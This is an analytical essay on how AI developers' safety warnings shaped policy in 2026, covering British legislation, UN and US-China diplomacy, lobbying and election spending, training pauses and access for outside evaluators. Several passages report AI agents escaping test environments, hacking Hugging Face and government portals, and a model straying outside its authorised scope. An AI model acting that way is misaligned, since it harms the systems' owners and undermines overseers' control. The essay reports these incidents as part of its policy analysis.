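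That arrangement failed in 2026. In September Burnham faced questions in Parliament about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had called for independent testing and may have had no choice but to withhold the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. By 12 October the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

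Two British parliamentary committees called for AI legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model or stop a release, and of any duty to report incidents. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause risky training and prohibit deployment.

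The committee's proposal goes about as far as the outline Amodei published, but it came twelve days earlier, so it cannot have been a response to it. In its summary, the committee said that incidents had damaged trust, citing AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. Former employees told the committee about commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking up. Developers also gave evidence, but they assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, which is closer to an argument against new law than to a warning.

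The UK government preferred to amend an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and water companies. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate where necessary, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that nothing yet bound the developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

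Accounts of the resulting clause differ. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thought it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In *Cyber security*, Miller described a much narrower power to gather information after people lose oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. The government rejected an amendment that would have created a "kill switch", arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere.

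Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, says that many people attribute the clause to the attack on Hugging Face. The wording supports his account, since "loss of oversight or control" of an agent fits that attack well. After the attack, a parliamentary committee had also asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The evidence that an incident led to this clause is stronger than the evidence that a company's warning did.

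### Burnham's change of mind

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He wanted the G20 group of large economies, which Britain would chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November of that year. He asked for four guardrails. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

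10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is unusually direct evidence that developers influenced a head of government's thinking. It attributes Burnham's view that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement to his conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI labs. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and asked both what governments should do.

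But there were other causes in the same few days. AISI sent Burnham a letter on 29 November, and the Department for Work and Pensions had just taken services offline after a cyberattack that Burnham believed was carried out with AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who credits the attack and the letter. The department announced the attack on the same Saturday as the calls to Amodei and Hassabis, so the dates don't show which mattered most.

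AISI had itself found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The institute was more cautious than Burnham about self-improvement. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the institute's letter called it highly uncertain whether systems would ever build more capable successors without people.

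In Britain, the developers' warnings may have had their longest-lasting effect through the institute. Their 2023 warnings helped put AI safety on Rishi Sunak's agenda, and he founded the institute that autumn. Three years later, it could tell another prime minister about the danger without relying only on what the companies chose to say, although it still relied on them for access to their models.

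Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and cited another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing and cyber defence. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill, so developers had no new legal duties.

### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Amodei made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to the public had to help. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

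He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each system safe, but said the problem was bigger than one company. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, objected at the same meeting. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices. He was arguing that governments should not treat those choices as an excuse to do nothing.

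In response, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said that countries should build their own expertise and share best practices. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and Britain and France also wanted governments to do more. But the United States can veto any council resolution, and neither report mentions one. The briefing did not produce the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs, which already existed.

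On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risk within a year. Business Standard reports that it would cover testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. This overlaps heavily with Amodei's requests, but Guterres had supported an international AI agency since 2023 and also complained that power was moving from states to a few companies. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that Amodei influenced him. Guterres was also still asking governments to begin the discussions.

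### The United States and China

In September Amodei also proposed, as the third step of his plan, that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Thirteen days later the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

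Diplomacy between the United States and China is a more ordinary explanation for the announcement than Amodei's essay, although the timing fits the essay. The announcement came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and officials had discussed a notification system beforehand. The two countries had also discussed AI under Joe Biden. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

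The result was also much weaker than what Amodei wanted. He was concerned with how each side could verify that the other was keeping its promises, but a hotline provides no means of verification and does not slow anyone down. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington would convince Beijing that an American AI agent inside Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. To use the hotline in such a case, the two governments would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The September announcement left both questions open.

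Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

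Amodei, meanwhile, called on 30 November for the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. He argued that a larger American lead would give companies room to develop models more carefully. The United States could impose these restrictions and still negotiate limits on AI with China, as it negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union during a trade embargo. But China has less reason to agree to inspections or a slower pace with a country that is openly trying to keep it behind.

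### Australia's inquiry

Australia opened an inquiry in 2026 after one of OpenAI's agents entered a government data portal. It had responded less urgently to the developers' warnings. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its national plan, published in December 2025, relied mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute.

The intrusion is enough to explain the inquiry, since a government would normally investigate a break-in to its own systems regardless of what AI executives had said. Developers' disclosures may still have affected the response. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including the portal. Such an admission gives officials a specific event to investigate and a company to question, although it is not a warning that governance is lagging.

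## Why do critics distrust the warnings, and do the companies' money and conduct support them?

Many critics of the warnings doubt the companies' motives as well as their arguments. They suspect the companies of wanting to hold back competitors, advertise their products, draw attention away from present harms, or look responsible without giving anything up.

### Do the warnings seek rules that burden rivals?

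In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Regulatory capture means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms within it, at the public's expense. If Sacks is right, Anthropic is frightening legislators into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

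In a more careful version of this argument, Frazier says that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies and so could concentrate power, one of the dangers Amodei himself warns about. Amodei answers that the revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws spare small developers the heaviest duties. Frazier notes that startups dispute this, because a small company might still have to produce the same paperwork if a large customer asks for it.

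Anthropic's motives are harder to judge on open models. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to The AI Daily Brief (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it loses customers to free alternatives. It also has a safety reason, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Either reason could explain why it didn't sign.

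The reporter Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is a judgement of character, but some evidence supports it. Anthropic's proposals would put the heaviest duties on Anthropic itself and a handful of companies of similar size. If Anthropic was trying to win over the government, the strategy had also gone badly, since the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon and suspended its models.

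Other critics fear the opposite kind of capture, where the rules are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project see this risk in Amodei's November outline. Anthropic's October draft bill fits this charge better than it fits Sacks's, because limiting the government's power to block models protects large developers from the state but does little to hold back small ones.

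### Do the warnings advertise the product?

A company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay on pacing and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

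Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software engineer, points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already described the delay as a risk to investors, because safety measures could slow the company down and cost it revenue. After the listing, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible conduct.

The essay came too late to raise the price of the offering, though it could still help the shares. Amodei had been warning about AI for years before the public could buy shares. Some of his staff go further. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation alarmed Congress in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators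 permanent access to the company*. This message is unlikely to have been marketing, since it came two months before a stock listing and could have put off investors.

The publicity charge is therefore more convincing about the timing and presentation of particular announcements than about the beliefs behind them.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, every hearing about extinction takes time away from dealing with biased hiring software, deepfake pornography and misinformation, which already hurt people.

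*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into causal steps and questions several of them, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract people from present harms.

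Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes people worry less about AI's current problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

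Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

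The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
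| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the large number of tests. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance by that standard. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was slightly positive, and participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

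This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss other harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, because committees have a limited number of hearings, while participants in an experiment can worry about every harm at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

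At least one vote in Congress counts against the objection that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms. In 2025, after two years of such warnings, senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws mainly out of concern for children and artists.

### Do the companies ask for rules they know will not pass?

A company can look responsible without having to change what it does by requesting a law that has no chance of passing. Tech Trenches makes a similar point about Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

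Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Amodei's November essay is very good but predicts that Anthropic will in practice oppose strong safety laws. As a test, he proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has said he intends to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive. By early December, he had not had time to show whether he meant it.

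Anthropic can reply that it supported the California and Illinois laws, both of which passed, and that its critics leave it no acceptable choice. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that a federal law on frontier safety could pass if it overrode state rules on the same narrow subjects. Anthropic's draft a year later proposed roughly that bargain, and critics called it weak. When Amodei then asked for more, they doubted he was serious.

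This objection also conflicts with Sacks's. A rule can burden small rivals only if a legislature passes it, so the same proposal cannot be both an attempt to hurt competitors and an empty gesture.

### Why is a costly act better evidence than an essay?

An essay is weak evidence of sincerity because a company that did not believe its own warnings could also publish one. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and expects 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones to publish such an essay. Reading the essay should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 53%. If the reader expects 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of insincere ones to give up a profitable release, seeing a company do so should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%.

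These numbers are invented, but they show that a costly action is evidence of a company's sincerity only if insincere companies are less likely to take it. If a delay pleases investors enough to recover its cost, an insincere company would also delay.

Sincerity and self-interest can coexist. A surgeon who earns more from operating may honestly believe that her patients need operations. Amodei relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, so that rivals will copy those practices. If this works, being careful helps Anthropic hire people, so its careful behaviour is weaker evidence of its motives, though still as useful to the public.

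A sincere company can also be wrong. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but thinks the company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

### What did the developers spend on lobbying?

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table shows the totals for the two developers that issued most of the warnings.

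| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.21 or $0.28 million | $0.72 million | $3.1 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $3.75 million |

The 2026 figures are the half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* plus the third-quarter filings listed in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The oldest figures are less certain. For Anthropic's first year of lobbying, Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives a lower number than PowerMap (2026). OpenAI's 2023 total and Anthropic's 2024 total also come from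 PowerMap.

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend far less on lobbying than Meta, which spent $26.29 million in 2025 (Particle.news, *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*). In 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Its spending in those two quarters exceeded what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in the first three quarters. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, and Microsoft about $5 million.

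Filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not what it asked for. In the third quarter, Anthropic's subjects included child safety, export controls on chips and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and protection from competition law for rivals that share information. Developers would need that protection to slow down together, but they would also need it to cooperate for worse reasons.

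*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO adds that the companies' positions vary. Spending on the 2026 elections shows how much they differ.

### How did the companies' money affect the 2026 elections?

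Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It launched in August 2025 and wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Almost all of that $50.3 million came from four donors: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. By the following June, the money tied to Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had reached $100 million, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

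OpenAI says it is independent of the group, although its policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. The gift from Brockman, OpenAI's president, is therefore better evidence about him than about the company. It is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support for state laws in 2026. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

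Anthropic gave money directly to the other side. By June it had given $20 million to the network around Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which would bring the company's total to about $40 million.

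By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its win rate was higher partly because it backed many people in safe seats who would have won without it.

Voters had the clearest choice in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. Elsewhere, two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the network transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

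Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew after the primaries.

Anthropic's $40 million gift is some evidence against Bullock's view that the company only pretends to want regulation. The money helped elect the author of SB 1047, a stricter bill than Anthropic had been willing to endorse fully. But the sacrifice was small, about 0.05% of what the company raised in its stock offering.

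### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

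A promise to pause requires nothing of a company until a pause is due. Anthropic dropped its promise just as its models were becoming capable enough to make a pause likely, which is a good reason to give less weight to its other voluntary promises. But dropping it also supports the company's warning that, without a law, competition would push developers to cut back on safety.

### How much did the pauses and delays cost?

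Both companies nevertheless paused some work later that year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

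In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another incident. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

These decisions caused delays and probably reduced revenue. However, a company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers could face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has strong reasons to stop whatever it believes about extinction. The shelved release is better evidence than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted before the public could use the model. Even so, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since few businesses would want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions.

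Anthropic delayed its next model, though no particular incident prompted it to. Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called a delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may explain little of the rise.

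The delay was also small compared with the pace of Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a developer that made no progress for six weeks would make as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying covers only research meant to make later models more capable. The company may still use a new model immediately for work on alignment, security and safety, and it decides which research counts as safety work. Much research could serve both purposes. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions also improves the product.

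### Did embedded evaluators get the access the companies promised?

In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

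Anthropic later gave six METR researchers access on much better terms, as UA.News describes in *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the two arrangements, and its details of OpenAI's agreements come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
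|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and tools roughly like those of the risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task, without access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information freely | Limits on whom assessors may talk to |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Separate technical questions, none of them whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments |
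| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it, but may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information | Varies: Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic has therefore nearly kept its promise with one evaluator. Other evaluators work under tighter rules, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's permission to publish.

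OpenAI has improved on its summer pilot. In that pilot, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who was escorted on site, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from their public summary. Apollo can now explain how removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo's team will stay for only four months and Transluce's for six weeks, and METR's assessment of a large training run is narrower than the one it had proposed.

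Thezvi concludes that this falls short of Altman's pledge, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to bargain when Altman had already promised access. The three had a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main complaint. OpenAI also reasonably worries that an outsider with free access could take its secrets to a rival.

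### Have voluntary measures prepared the way for law?

Some voluntary measures became law, including safety frameworks and outside reviews of a developer's procedures. Because companies had already adopted these measures, legislators could see that they were workable, and the companies had less reason to fight them. The METR agreement could help in the same way, because it already lists some of the secrets a company may protect from embedded evaluators, such as customer data and model designs.

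Voluntary measures have also served as a substitute for binding rules. In 2025 OpenAI offered the White House voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. It now presents its four assessments as a way to meet the White House Accord, and its announcement did not mention Altman's stricter pledge. The assessments seem to have replaced that pledge before any legislature was involved.

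Even a law may leave a developer's most demanding promises voluntary. As thezvi points out, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it files under the law, so keeping the policy separate may limit what the state can enforce.

Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The record of 2026 supports him. The measures that became law mostly required what careful developers already did with little burden. Pauses and employee-level access were much more burdensome, and in the United States they still depended on the companies' consent.

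## What do studies of lobbying and the record of other industries suggest?

Political scientists have studied lobbying for decades, mostly on issues much less well known than AI. Their findings roughly show what usually happens when a company asks for a new law, and therefore how unusual the record since 2023 is.

### How often lobbying changes policy

Much research on lobbying starts from famous fights, which are unlikely to be typical. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Between 1999 and 2002 they chose American lobbyists from disclosure filings, giving the most active organisations the best chance of selection. They asked each lobbyist to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They then interviewed more than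 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for about four years.

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58. On the other 40, the change was usually significant (27 issues) rather than modest (13).

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in the three and a half years since Altman's first hearing. The same was true of most of the issues in the study, so Congress's inaction is weak evidence of how persuasive the warnings were.

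Money was a poor predictor of which side won. On the 64 issues the researchers could compare, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so 47% of the time. According to the synopsis of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

One reason is that rich and poor groups often work for the same side, so they win or lose together. Another is that a rich group's campaign often draws rich opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. On those issues, the richer side won six times out of seven when it was defending existing policy, but only five times out of twelve when it wanted a change. In the researchers' statistical model, a side seeking change had a 17% chance of getting some within two years if it was relatively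 poor (at the 20th percentile of resources) and a 32% chance if it was relatively rich (at the 80th).

The White House's position mattered much more. With other factors at typical values, a side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting it within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and 6% if it was. When the administration wanted change, the chance that existing policy would survive fell from 88% to 29%.

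A developer that asks Congress for binding rules is seeking change, and since January 2025 it has had to do so under a president who mostly opposed such rules. The 6% figure does not apply directly, because it comes from a handful of issues about 25 years ago. An administration also does not always get its way. The Senate removed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws even though senior members of the Trump administration backed it. Still, the study suggests that Trump's opposition explains the lack of a federal law better than anything the companies did or failed to do.

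These results do not show that money is harmless. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying, and that many issues never come up. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups help predict which policies the United States adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that these findings can both be true, because a few well-established groups can often get their way even if the total spending on each side cancels out. An AI company that wants no regulation starts with the policy it prefers and only has to keep it.

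### Public attention

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules decide who controls large companies, and so affect many jobs, but voters rarely notice them. His main finding, from the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. When few voters are paying attention, politicians tend to defer to managers, who know the subject best.

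If this applies to AI, a company that warns the public about its own technology loses some control over the political response, because the warning makes the issue more prominent and politicians then have to consider voters as well as the company. This fits what happened in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a slower pace and several members of Congress demanded far more.

It also fits the history of the state laws. The moratorium was easy to understand and provoked loud opposition, and it failed. The definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53 was obscure, and trade groups got it narrowed. New York's RAISE Act was popular but still lost its strongest provisions in private negotiations. Public attention seems to have affected whether there would be a law, while the companies had more influence over the details.

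A decade later, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) found that quiet politics had survived the rise of populism but that business had become more divided. Individual companies, above all the technology giants, were replacing trade associations as the main political actors. This can help governments, which can play companies off against one another. For example, when it became clear after the financial crisis that the British government would impose harsh reforms on large banks, each bank fought for its own interests instead of their common ones. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved somewhat similarly in Illinois in 2026, when both supported SB 315 but disagreed about whether developers should be protected from lawsuits.

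### Real support and strategic accommodation

A company may support a law because it wants the law, or because it expects some law to pass and wants to help write it. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson explored this problem in a 2002 article on American employers and the welfare state. Some scholars had argued that big business helped to create Social Security in 1935, since executives such as Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak backed it. Hacker and Pierson replied that the Depression had weakened business and that a large Democratic majority was determined to act. An executive who would have preferred no law still had good reason to support one he could not stop, and his support could later be mistaken for influence.

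Their argument suggests asking what a company wanted before the law became likely. OpenAI's support for state transparency laws looks more like accommodation, because it began in 2026, after California and New York had enacted theirs. Anthropic asked for such laws in October 2024, when no state had one, which looks more like genuine support. But California's legislature had passed SB 1047 two months earlier, and Anthropic may have been trying to prevent a stricter law. Accommodation also limits what preference attainment can show, because a company that asks for what it already expects to become law will appear to get what it wants.

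Support for regulation can also be both genuine and selfish. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of coalition he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from these laws because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers did not need to argue for them in public.

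The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in June 2023, with researchers who feared catastrophe as the Baptists and AI executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers. The comparison is a useful warning, but it does not show that a law is bad, because a ban on Sunday sales may do good or harm regardless of who profits from it. The comparison also applies to opponents of regulation. People who sincerely believe in open research can lend respectability to investors who would profit from having no rules, including Andreessen's own firm.

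### What researchers have measured about AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, to learn how the industry influences American policy and whether the result is regulatory capture. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law doesn't count as capture. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

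| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
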